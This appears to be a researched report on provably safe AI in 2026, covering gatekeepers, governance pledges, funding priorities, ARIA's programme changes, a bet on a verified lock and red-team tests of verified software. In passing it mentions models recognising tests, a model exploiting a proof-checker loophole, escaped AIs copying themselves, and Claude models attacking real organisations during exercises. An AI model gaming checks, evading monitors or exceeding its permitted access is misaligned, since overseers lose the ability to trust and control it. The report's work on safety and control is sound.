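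A gatekeeper could use the same principle. In the first tank example, any inflow up to 25 units was safe. A water company could prove to a regulator that tonight's inflow is at most 25 without revealing the exact figure, which a competitor might use to guess its costs. Cryptographers know how to do this efficiently for simple arithmetic. It is much harder for the billions of operations in a large neural network, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats faster methods as future work. Gatekeepers avoid some of this difficulty because the company has to prove only that the small checker accepted the action, not how the network chose it.

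*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching such a proof to an AI agent's important actions. It leaves the practical schemes, benchmarks and independent review for later work, and acknowledges that the specification gap would remain.

Neither method can prove facts about the world outside the computer. The water company's proof depends on a sensor reading of 80 units, and a broken or rigged sensor would make the proof useless. Similarly, under an agreement to limit computing power, attestation can show what a country's declared chips did but not that it has no undeclared ones, so rivals would still need inspections or intelligence to look for them.

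Dickson's limit therefore holds for physical machines, where cryptography can reduce inspection but not replace it. It is too pessimistic for software. The hardware that would extend these methods to whole data centres was still at the proposal stage in 2025, with options ranging from software changes on existing chips to entirely new chips.

### What governments asked for in 2026

None of the three best-known initiatives asks developers for a quantitative guarantee of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues define.

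Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They include France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The developers among them also promise ways to shut down the models they control, and agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text lists verification among its urgent priorities but does not mention proofs or set a numerical limit on risk. It acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models but offers no remedy. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacks teeth, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

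The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, which Britain wants the G20 countries to agree to during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes. The aims are compatible with quantitative guarantees but do not require them. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, plans to publish details of new international standards, which could be more specific.

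The institute has also acknowledged the problem that advocates of proof want to solve. It said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government's response resembles the advocates' plan to harden targets, but uses ordinary security measures. It ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and is preparing tougher rules for energy, water and health services.

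The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring numerical evidence of safety. Its rules for high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect, require developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. But developers choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and they can meet them with test results, without a world model or proof. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluation, adversarial testing, and steps to assess and reduce serious risks, but sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands, a claim close to Tegmark and Omohundro's second premise.

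None of the three therefore penalizes a developer for deploying a powerful AI without a gatekeeper. ARIA thinks a timely consensus on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

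## How the research compares with other safety work

Because no government requires gatekeepers, provable safety competes with other safety work for researchers and money. The main alternatives are interpretability, evaluation and alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims. Few people in the dispute want only one kind of work. They mostly disagree about how much to trust each kind and which kind additional researchers should work on.

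### Who ranks it where

Omohundro ranks formal methods above other safety work. He told Hatfield-Dodds that they are underrated and that any approach to safety that works against powerful AIs must use them. In his plans with Tegmark, other methods have a supporting role at best. Interpretability can extract an algorithm from a network so that people can prove properties of it, as in Tegmark's toy example of addition. They give evaluation little weight, and they intend a gatekeeper to work even if alignment training has failed. This ranking depends heavily on their premise that a superhuman AI will find every flaw.

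Ammann wants an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of research that offers the best available protection whenever dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives next year, people will have to rely on tests, monitoring and training, because nobody has a sound model of an electrical grid yet. If it takes ten years, a gatekeeper might be the strongest safeguard available, but only if somebody funds the research in the meantime. She calls guaranteed safe AI a critical part of the portfolio.

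Dougherty also favours a portfolio, but expects formal methods to contribute long hours of engineering more than new ideas about AI. AI control research tries to limit the damage a possibly hostile AI can do. One researcher in that field told Dougherty that their survival plan relied a lot on SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and asked for help making sure it wasn't broken. On this view, proof is useful partly because the other safety methods run on ordinary software that an AI could attack. In late 2025 Dougherty renamed a newsletter about progress in guaranteed safe AI to *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) and focused it more explicitly on security.

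Hatfield-Dodds also likes verified software, but says developing it is no substitute for working on AI safety. In reply to Ammann's essay, he wrote that fixing the sorry state of software security would be great but "it's not really an AI safety agenda". Another participant objected that security and safety are inseparable, because if a developer aligned a powerful AI, a hostile state could steal a copy and use it to defeat the developer's plans. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that security can be part of a safety agenda, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of the danger it removes, since preventing the theft of a safe AI doesn't make an unsafe one safe.

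Dickson ranks the research lowest among defences against the major threats. Someone who shares Dickson's view that strong guarantees about the physical world are not achievable in the near term would use other protections against threats such as AI-designed viruses, and reserve verification for software.

One participant in the same discussion agreed with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk but worked on guaranteed safe AI anyway, because better language models strengthen that approach. Evaluation may become less reliable as models improve, since a more capable model is more likely to recognise a test. Even people who rank proof below other safety work today therefore have some reason to expect its ranking to rise.

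### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, has changed his position the most. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview, he calls himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", and his earlier plan treated unsafe AI "kind of like uranium". Under that plan, engineers would keep the AI in a containment vessel and take out only products that came with proofs of their correctness.

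When Dalrymple's programme dropped its specialised AI systems in November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributed the decision to the speed of frontier AI progress and said the agency's conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years in charge, as ARIA (2026) announced in April. He now works on what he calls "Alignment with Awakening", which draws on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks.

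By July he put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, down from 70% in 2022, according to the podcast summary in StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). According to the summary, he lowered his estimate because ordinary alignment training, including training on written principles, had been unexpectedly successful. He thinks recent models show signs of real wisdom as a result. He expects coalitions of aligned AIs to defend people against rogue ones.

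Dalrymple now works on alignment rather than proof, which is significant because he was the lead author of the 2024 paper. But his new evidence is mostly about how models behave, and he argued in that paper that behaviour in tests cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous systems. In October, METR's reviewers expressed little confidence in the tests of Claude's aims. Dalrymple could be right about today's models, but he would need to explain why his earlier argument doesn't apply to them.

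Dalrymple's lower estimate of extinction risk also reduces the value of every kind of safety research. Suppose a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 45%, the middle of his old range, the programme would reduce it by 4.5 percentage points. If the risk is 6.5%, the middle of his January range, the reduction would be 0.65 points, about a seventh as much. Interpretability and evaluation lose value in the same proportion, so the lower estimate alone doesn't make proof a lower priority relative to them. It does favour work with other benefits, such as making hospitals harder to hack.

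Tegmark shows no sign of a similar change, and in 2026 he supervised Yao's thesis on automating verified programs.

Ammann still defends the 2024 approach, but her programme now focuses on more immediate uses. It is building tools that fleets of AI agents could use to produce verified software, microelectronics and control systems. In her profile for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, she describes her work as "AI assurance and civilisational resilience".

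### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Much of the ranking dispute is about whether to back a small chance of a large benefit. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of making general AI provably safe, which would be worth 100 units, and another has a 50% chance of securing some important software, which would be worth 8:

```
0.05 × 100 = 5
0.50 × 8   = 4
```

The numbers are invented, but they show why a funder can expect provable safety to fail and still support it. The case is fragile, however, because nobody can estimate the chance of success precisely enough to distinguish 3% from 5%, and at 3% the ambitious project is worth 3 and comes second.

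One research programme might produce both benefits. If they don't overlap, the programme is worth 9 units, and a critic who counts only the ambitious goal undervalues it. But a funder should also consider what would happen without the grant. If there is a 75% chance that somebody else would secure the software anyway, the grant adds only a quarter of the 4 units that secure software is worth, or 1 unit on average.

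Overlap between safeguards matters as well, as it does for an aircraft's redundant sensors. Suppose alignment training misses 10% of the dangerous actions an AI might take. The table compares several choices for a second safeguard, such as a gatekeeper:

| Second safeguard | Misses on its own | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 10% | 1% |
| Less reliable, but independent | 30% | 3% |
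| Partly overlapping (correlation 0.5) | 10% | 5.5% |
| Misses the same actions | 10% | 10% |

A safeguard that misses 30% of dangerous actions can be a better addition than one that misses 10%, if it fails for different reasons than the existing safeguards. This is the best argument for using proof alongside other methods, even if it is less reliable than its advocates hope. A model that recognises one behavioural test may recognise the next, so a new test may fail for the same reason as existing ones, whereas a gatekeeper doesn't depend on the AI being unaware of it.

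Failures of alignment training and the gatekeeper are not fully independent. If alignment training fails, the gatekeeper may have to check an AI that is looking for gaps in the gatekeeper's world model. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions overall, but the gatekeeper misses 60% of those that alignment training fails to prevent. Then 6% of dangerous actions get past both safeguards, instead of the 1% expected if the failures were independent. Both safeguards can also rely on the same false assumption, such as that a test environment has no internet connection.

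### What the work yields without full success

The research is most likely to produce secure software. This would help against an escaped AI, which might need to break into other computers to copy itself or gain resources. Dougherty argues that such an AI would have a harder time taking over if the power grid were well protected. Verified software wouldn't stop the AI from manipulating people, and it helps only where somebody installs it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons installation may be delayed, including regulation of updates to medical devices and fear of lawsuits.

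Many people would pay for some of this work even if they weren't concerned about superhuman AI. Anthropic assigned staff to the project that verified 123 libraries, and Keles reports rapid growth in verification start-ups, some of which have begun to show economic value in software. Other methods are also used for the same purpose. The company AISLE, for example, found 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, apparently without formal methods.

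But commercial money will not necessarily go to the systems that matter most for AI risk. Dougherty warned in *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that venture capital invested in formal methods does not improve AI security by default. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026) recommends assuming that gains in formal methods won't reach AI security unless people direct them there. A power company might pay for protection against criminals, but it has little reason to pay for protection against an AI far more capable than any criminal. Philanthropists could make more difference by funding that extra protection than by funding the verification of software that companies will soon verify themselves. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions that several philanthropic organisations have already asked how to fund formal methods against AI-driven crime.

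Protecting model weights is more closely connected to catastrophic risk. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes data centres designed to keep hostile states from obtaining models. They would combine formal methods, strict separation between parts of the system, and devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built now with proven technology.

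Researchers are also trying to verify the software that runs models for users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to produce such software with machine-checked guarantees. Many customers' queries can share one processor, so a failure to keep them apart could expose private data. An attack that stopped the service could affect the businesses and governments that rely on it. ARIA funds the project, which involves Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university. A smaller system, muInference, already runs a minimal program for serving a model on the seL4 kernel.

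Developers have a commercial reason to protect weights that took billions of dollars to produce. They may still spend too little, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that hostile states pose threats beyond what any one company can handle, and call for public funding of security measures that companies can't justify commercially. But securing weights doesn't help with open-weight models, or with a developer who uses a dangerous model legitimately.

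A third product, specifications that outsiders can audit, would probably attract less private money. A precise public rule is useful to regulators and a company's critics, but the company may prefer a vague one. Such a specification reduces catastrophic risk only if it covers a serious danger and somebody enforces it. Shared definitions could make specifications easier to write. CSLib, a Lean library led by Clark Barrett, Swarat Chaudhuri and others, is meant to provide them for computer science, as Lean's main library does for mathematics. Dougherty is unsure how much it will help, because real software rarely resembles the problems in an undergraduate course.

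Formal methods can also supply training tasks that are hard to cheat on. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If a wrong but persuasive answer can fool the grader, the model learns to be persuasive. A proof checker is much harder to fool, although a model can still exploit a bug in the checker or a loophole in the specification, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it proposed using Lean's built-in addition. VeriSoftBench has 500 such tasks from 23 real projects, including compilers and smart contracts.

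These tasks prevent one kind of cheating, but only on work with a formal answer. A model that learns honest proof-writing may still flatter a user who asks for advice. Training on proofs also makes models more capable, including at attacking software. Kathleen Fisher, who runs ARIA, and Gopal Sarma want developers to favour defence over attack by using tests and training tasks that make the next models better at defence, according to Dougherty's newsletter. This kind of training is the weakest reason to spend scarce safety money on formal methods, because AI companies profit from models that program well and would pay for most of it anyway.

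### What expert rankings can show

In a July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues tried to rank this work against alternatives. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored possible priorities for AI security. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. Importance is the average rating, while cost-effectiveness also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

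Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance and did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness:

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 1st | Outside top ten |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2nd | 6th |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 3rd | Outside top ten |
| Tamper-proof module for model weights | 8th | Outside top ten |
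| Formal verification of security properties | 9th | Outside top ten |
| Risk management for AI agents | 10th | 4th |
| Standards for adversarial testing | Outside top ten | 2nd |
| Threat modelling of AI attacks on its own infrastructure | Outside top ten | 5th |

The cost-effectiveness list fits Hatfield-Dodds's preferences fairly well, since he has long recommended threat modelling. The importance list somewhat supports Ammann and Dougherty. Neither list supports or tests the claim that proof is the only path. The agenda defines its ninth priority as provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as an AI copying itself out of a system without permission, which is a much narrower goal than making general AI safe. The other priorities in the two lists do not include alignment training or interpretability.

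The exact rankings also mean little with so few raters. If individual scores for an area typically differed from the average by one point, the average of 14 scores would have a standard error of about 0.27 points, so areas with similar scores could easily swap places in another workshop. The judgement of difficulty may also soon be out of date, since Anthropic announced its 123 verified libraries three months after the agenda appeared.

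Some contributors had a financial interest in the results. One author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, whose products are closely related to the agenda's recommendations on formal verification. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

Ratings of research areas can depend on who gives them. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts to score areas from a list of 105 on two scales of 1 to 5, one for importance and one for how much progress $10 million could buy. They encouraged the experts to rate only areas they knew well. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but specialists may be more hopeful about their own field than outsiders are, and specialists in one field may be more generous than those in another. Each area may also have few ratings. If each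 expert rated 20 areas, an area would receive about ten ratings on average.

In 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal methods practitioners. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the survey's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Practitioners are well placed to judge which parts of that infrastructure could be verified and how much work it would take. But they have no special knowledge of whether alignment training will succeed, so even a unanimous answer would not settle how proof compares with that training.

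Averages also hide the disagreement that matters most here. If half the raters give provable safety a 5 and half give it a 1, it averages 3, the same as an area that everyone rates 3. A funder might reasonably prefer the disputed area, because the enthusiasts could be right about a very large benefit. Raters also score each area separately, so the scores can't show whether a safeguard fails in the same cases as those already in use. In the example above, that made the difference between missing 1% of dangerous actions and missing 10%.

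## Bets, programmes and milestones that test the claim

Expert ratings record opinions about what will work. A few people and organisations have also set up tests, involving money, deadlines or attackers, that could prove such opinions wrong.

### The unpickable lock

One project on the 2024 list by Goldhaber and Omohundro was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that an attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone tried to pick it. He called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Goldhaber agreed that the lock was a compact crux for much of the agenda, and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he was saying the projects should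 happen, not that they would. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would formally specify the popular machine-learning methods with useful bounds on their behaviour, but nobody took that bet.

A lock is small and cheap, yet proving that one cannot be picked raises most of the difficulties in the wider dispute. The designer needs a model of how metal parts move, bend and wear, a definition of picking, and a proof that no lock fitting the model can be picked. A factory then has to make locks that match the model, and skilled people have to try to open them. The designer does not need to model a human body or mind, so it would be hard to blame a failure on an unfair choice of problem.

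The two men agreed these terms:

- By the end of 2026, somebody must have produced a formally verified design whose proof rules out mechanical picking, and made at least three consistent copies. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The proof must hold for at least a thousand different keys.
- Lock pickers can study the design in advance, as they can with ordinary locks.
- If experts make credible attempts by the end of 2027 and all of them fail, Goldhaber wins. If one succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
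- If nobody can tell whether the locks were really produced, or no expert makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

Goldhaber questioned the rule about three copies, arguing that even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock somebody can make only once is not practical, and that a picker might bend a part of the only copy a few hours into a contest. The two did not define picking. One commenter argued that finding a good definition is a large part of the problem, so an arbiter should judge afterwards whether the proof used an adequate one. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds chose as arbiter a member of the team that runs the LessWrong forum, who expects to follow the team's majority vote.

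The definition of picking matters even if the mechanism is perfect. If a lock has only a thousand possible keys and each takes ten seconds to try, an attacker with a full set can open it in under three hours. The designer would have to allow many more keys, or persuade the arbiter that trying every key does not count as picking.

Locks designed without a proof have a poor record. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that moves the key inside the mechanism, out of reach of ordinary picks, before testing it. A lock picker inserted a blank brass key, gently forced the lock to turn until its pins marked the brass, filed the marked places and tried again. The lock opened after more than an hour, although its designer had added a plastic pin to stop this attack.

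An earlier "unpickable" lock, from 2020, used something close to Omohundro's proposed principle of separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. According to a reader's comment, the lock copied the key's measurements onto intermediate pins and tested those. Another lock picker still found several easy ways in. The principle did not protect the lock as built, and a proof of security would have to rule out every such way in.

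Goldhaber later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one project combining software with physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI alone could speed up the work. If we ignore the neutral outcomes, his bet breaks even when his chance of winning, p, satisfies

```
p × $10,000 = (1 − p) × $1,000
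          p = 1/11, or about 9%
```

He had come to think the bet was roughly fair at best. Neither man had announced a settlement by July 2026. The first deadline is 31 December, and Hatfield-Dodds looks very likely to win.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build a verified lock, we learn little about whether one is possible. He had offered to discuss making his bets conditional on a registered attempt, which would have tested that more directly. A win would still be modest evidence against the optimism of 2024. AI has since formalised some of the longest proofs in mathematics, but this has not led anyone to build a verified lock, which suggests that writing proofs was not the main obstacle.

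### ARIA's change of course

The largest organised test was Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. In Dalrymple's original thesis, the goal was to show that a gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. Dalrymple divided the work into three parts, each meant to answer a specific doubt:

| Doubt | Planned demonstration | Outcome by December 2026 |
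|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians model power grids, epidemics and other systems | Continues, with more money and wider aims |
| A provably safe AI could not compete | A trained controller, in simulation, with proven limits on risk and better performance than uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled this part |
| Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation running one in production | ARIA moved the focus to cybersecurity |

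Dalrymple also hoped to change how rival developers and states saw their choices. He guessed that people expected safe superhuman AI to take 30 years of research and to yield only 3% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime. Nobody would agree to wait on those terms. If the research took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5%, he calculated, the rivals would face a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate. He thought the true figures after a successful programme might be ten years and 20%. The calculation relied on a simplified model of the rivals, but it made the political aim unusually explicit.

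The machine-learning part was to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He explained in a November 2025 interview with ARIA that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon without the programme's help. The agency's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

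ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems. The plan had been to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general chat service. This made most sense if developers kept the most dangerous AI off the open market, but ARIA concluded that faster progress had ruled this out.

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann gave two reasons for the overall change. The first was that AI had progressed faster than expected, so the £18 million would do more good if spent on tools that any AI could use. The second was that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack.

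The first reason applies to only part of the cancelled work. General-purpose models did learn to write proofs, so paying for a specialised one would have been wasteful. But the winning organisation would also have had to train a controller, prove limits on its risk and show that it outperformed ordinary controllers. Better theorem proving does not show that anyone can do all of that at a competitive price.

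The second reason is a political retreat. Dalrymple wanted rivals to agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees, but ARIA no longer plans around such an agreement. Its new goal of protecting power stations and hospitals is much smaller, but useful whether or not rivals agree.

ARIA stopped the programme before the decisive part, so neither critics nor advocates can fairly cite it as evidence about whether guarantees for physical systems are achievable. Ammann still plans to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, since the benefit the programme gets from AI depends partly on how well aligned the AI is. A proof checker removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, but careless or dishonest AI work on specifications would still slow the programme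 down.

The published results on physical systems are early. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's account includes no proven limit on risk and no measured failure rate to compare with such a limit. A second round of applications for the new cybersecurity work closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In December ARIA had not yet announced which teams it would fund.

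### Verified software under attack

The precedent for ARIA's new direction is HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, led it. Its researchers built high-assurance software for vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. When the programme began, professional attackers could easily take over such vehicles.

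The researchers ran seL4 on one of the helicopter's computers and used the kernel's proven separation to keep programs apart, without verifying the whole helicopter. Unverified software, including a copy of Linux, ran in a sealed compartment. The design assumed that attackers might take over that compartment and relied on the kernel to stop them from getting any further.

The attackers, known as a red team, had six weeks and far more help than a real intruder could expect. They could read the source code, and on the helicopter they started with full control of the compartment that handled the camera. They crashed that compartment but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight computer. In a later demonstration, the helicopter came under attack in flight, with pilots aboard as a precaution, and kept flying safely.

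This is better evidence than a test by the software's own developers, because skilled people tried to defeat the software and failed. It supports the specific claim that verified separation can contain an attacker who already controls part of a machine. This matters for AI safety because a developer might want to contain an AI in the same way. But the proofs did not show that the helicopter would fly safely in all conditions, and they would not have stopped someone from jamming its radio or sending it a false satellite position.

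HACMS also did not make verification common. Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal methods are clearly useful in principle but have never quite become demonstrably useful in practice at scale. Attackers have meanwhile become much stronger. According to ARIA's call for proposals, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Six weeks of attacks by humans in the 2010s are therefore weak evidence of what a verified system can withstand today.

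ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call would repeat the experiment against attackers who use AI. ARIA plans to fund three to six teams of builders and one independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team spends a week attacking it, and everyone spends a week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The attackers can watch the whole development process. Repeating the cycle would show where the proofs stop protecting people, which a single contest cannot do.

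Even complete success would leave many security failures unaddressed. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that work by sending data to a running system, which it estimates cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The claim excludes deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers, physical side channels and configuration mistakes, such as the one that let Claude models attack real organisations during hacking exercises.

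Builders and attackers also need to agree in advance on what a proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both statements could be true if the bugs were in unverified parts of libraries that users thought of as verified. ARIA's teams must declare their specification and the attacks they mean to resist before the red team starts, which should make such disputes easier to settle.

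### The challenge problems of 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro ended their paper with 13 research problems that they hoped readers would solve. They set no pass marks, so the verdicts below are judgements:

| Problem | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automate formal verification | Largely met when somebody supplies a good specification |
| Build verification benchmarks | Largely met, with more than 12,000 problems in one benchmark |
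| Verify probabilistic programs | Partly met; theory exists, but few large applications |
| Verify quantum programs | Partly met; suitable logics exist, some older than the paper |
| Automate mechanistic interpretability | Not met; bounds for whole models remain uninformative |
| Build interpretability benchmarks | Partly met, for small networks with known mechanisms |
| Create a framework for provably compliant hardware | Not met beyond digital circuits |
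| Create a framework for provably compliant governance | Not met |
| Prove that a device detects tampering | Not met for every physically possible attack |
| Make provably valid sensors | Not met |
| Design hardware so that inspectors can detect hidden flaws | Not met |
| Make networks provably robust to attack | Partly met, for software with a limited number of hostile members |
| Develop useful applications | Partly met, mostly in software |

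AI has helped most with the first two problems, which concern programs and proofs. It has helped much less with the problems about physical devices and institutions, which Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also needs to solve. For example, they want chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps sending them digital tokens, so that the regulator could shut down a dangerous AI by withholding them. A verified program could check the tokens, but an owner who can bypass the chip's sensors could get around that check.

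Tamper detection shows why the physical problems are hard. A device can protect its secret keys by erasing them whenever its sensors detect an intrusion. The sensors must be sensitive enough to catch an attacker, but not so sensitive that an attacker can disable the device just by shaking or heating it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this danger and ask for a precise rule about when to warn other devices and when to erase the keys. Such a rule depends on measurements of real sensors as much as on proof.

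The list also contains no problem that requires a complete system to compete with ordinary AI, so researchers could solve all 13 without showing that anybody would use the result.

### What would count as progress

A good milestone has a pass mark that both sides accept beforehand. For a physical system, the pass mark could be a proven limit on how often the system breaks its specification. Engineers would then compare the measured rate with that limit.

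Suppose a team proves that an AI controlling a water network will cause at most one violation per 10,000 hours on average. Confirming that limit with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours of operation without a violation. A hundred networks could collect those hours in under two weeks, but the hours could be pooled only if violations on different networks were independent. Two weeks in summer also would not test how the AI handles frozen pipes.

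A bad model could fail much sooner. If violations are independent and the limit is correct, the chance of five or more in the first 10,000 hours is at most about 0.4%. Five violations would be strong evidence that the model is wrong, even though the proof was valid.

The milestones below run from software to general AI:

| Milestone | Status in December 2026 | What success would show | What failure would show |
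|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that widely used software cannot crash | Achieved for test programs built from 123 libraries | AI can make narrow proofs about existing code affordable | Already passed |
| Verified components withstand repeated attacks by AI | HACMS withstood people; ARIA has yet to announce its teams | Verified software can resist much stronger attackers | Attackers can get in through what the proofs leave out |
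| Infrastructure operators widely install verified firewalls | Dalrymple proposed one as a demonstration | Owners will accept the cost and disruption | Adoption is a bigger obstacle than proof |
| Experts fail to pick a verified lock | No sign of a verified lock | Proof can protect a simple physical object from an adversary | If somebody seriously tried, even simple physical models miss attacks |
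| An AI-written model of an unfamiliar physical system holds up on data the AI never saw | No serious test for grids, epidemics or biology | Modelling is becoming cheaper as well as proof | Dickson was right that AI would help little with models |
| An AI-controlled physical system stays within its proven violation rate and outperforms existing controls | ARIA dropped its planned demonstration | Useful sound models are possible outside computing | The model is unsound, or safe only because it is too cautious |
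| A general agent behind gatekeepers competes with an unrestricted one | Not achieved | Provable safety can scale to general AI | The approach suits narrow uses, or needs a law to support it |

More success with software would change few minds about general AI, because Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already accept that verification works there. A test on a physical system with a measured violation rate would be the most informative next step. Ammann expects useful sound models of power grids and water treatment, while Hatfield-Dodds called the idea risible, so one of them would have to reconsider. A test on a grid would not settle the argument about biology, because Dalrymple deliberately looked for applications that scientists already understand and can predict in principle, where the difficulty is mainly the number of parts.

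How much value a gatekeeper must deliver to meet the last milestone depends on whether rivals agree to use gatekeepers. Under Dalrymple's original assumptions, they might agree to gatekeepers that delivered just over 5% of unrestricted AI's value. Without an agreement, a gatekeeper must nearly match its competitors. The hypothetical delivery company that could do 39% of its work behind a gatekeeper would easily meet the first standard but not the second.
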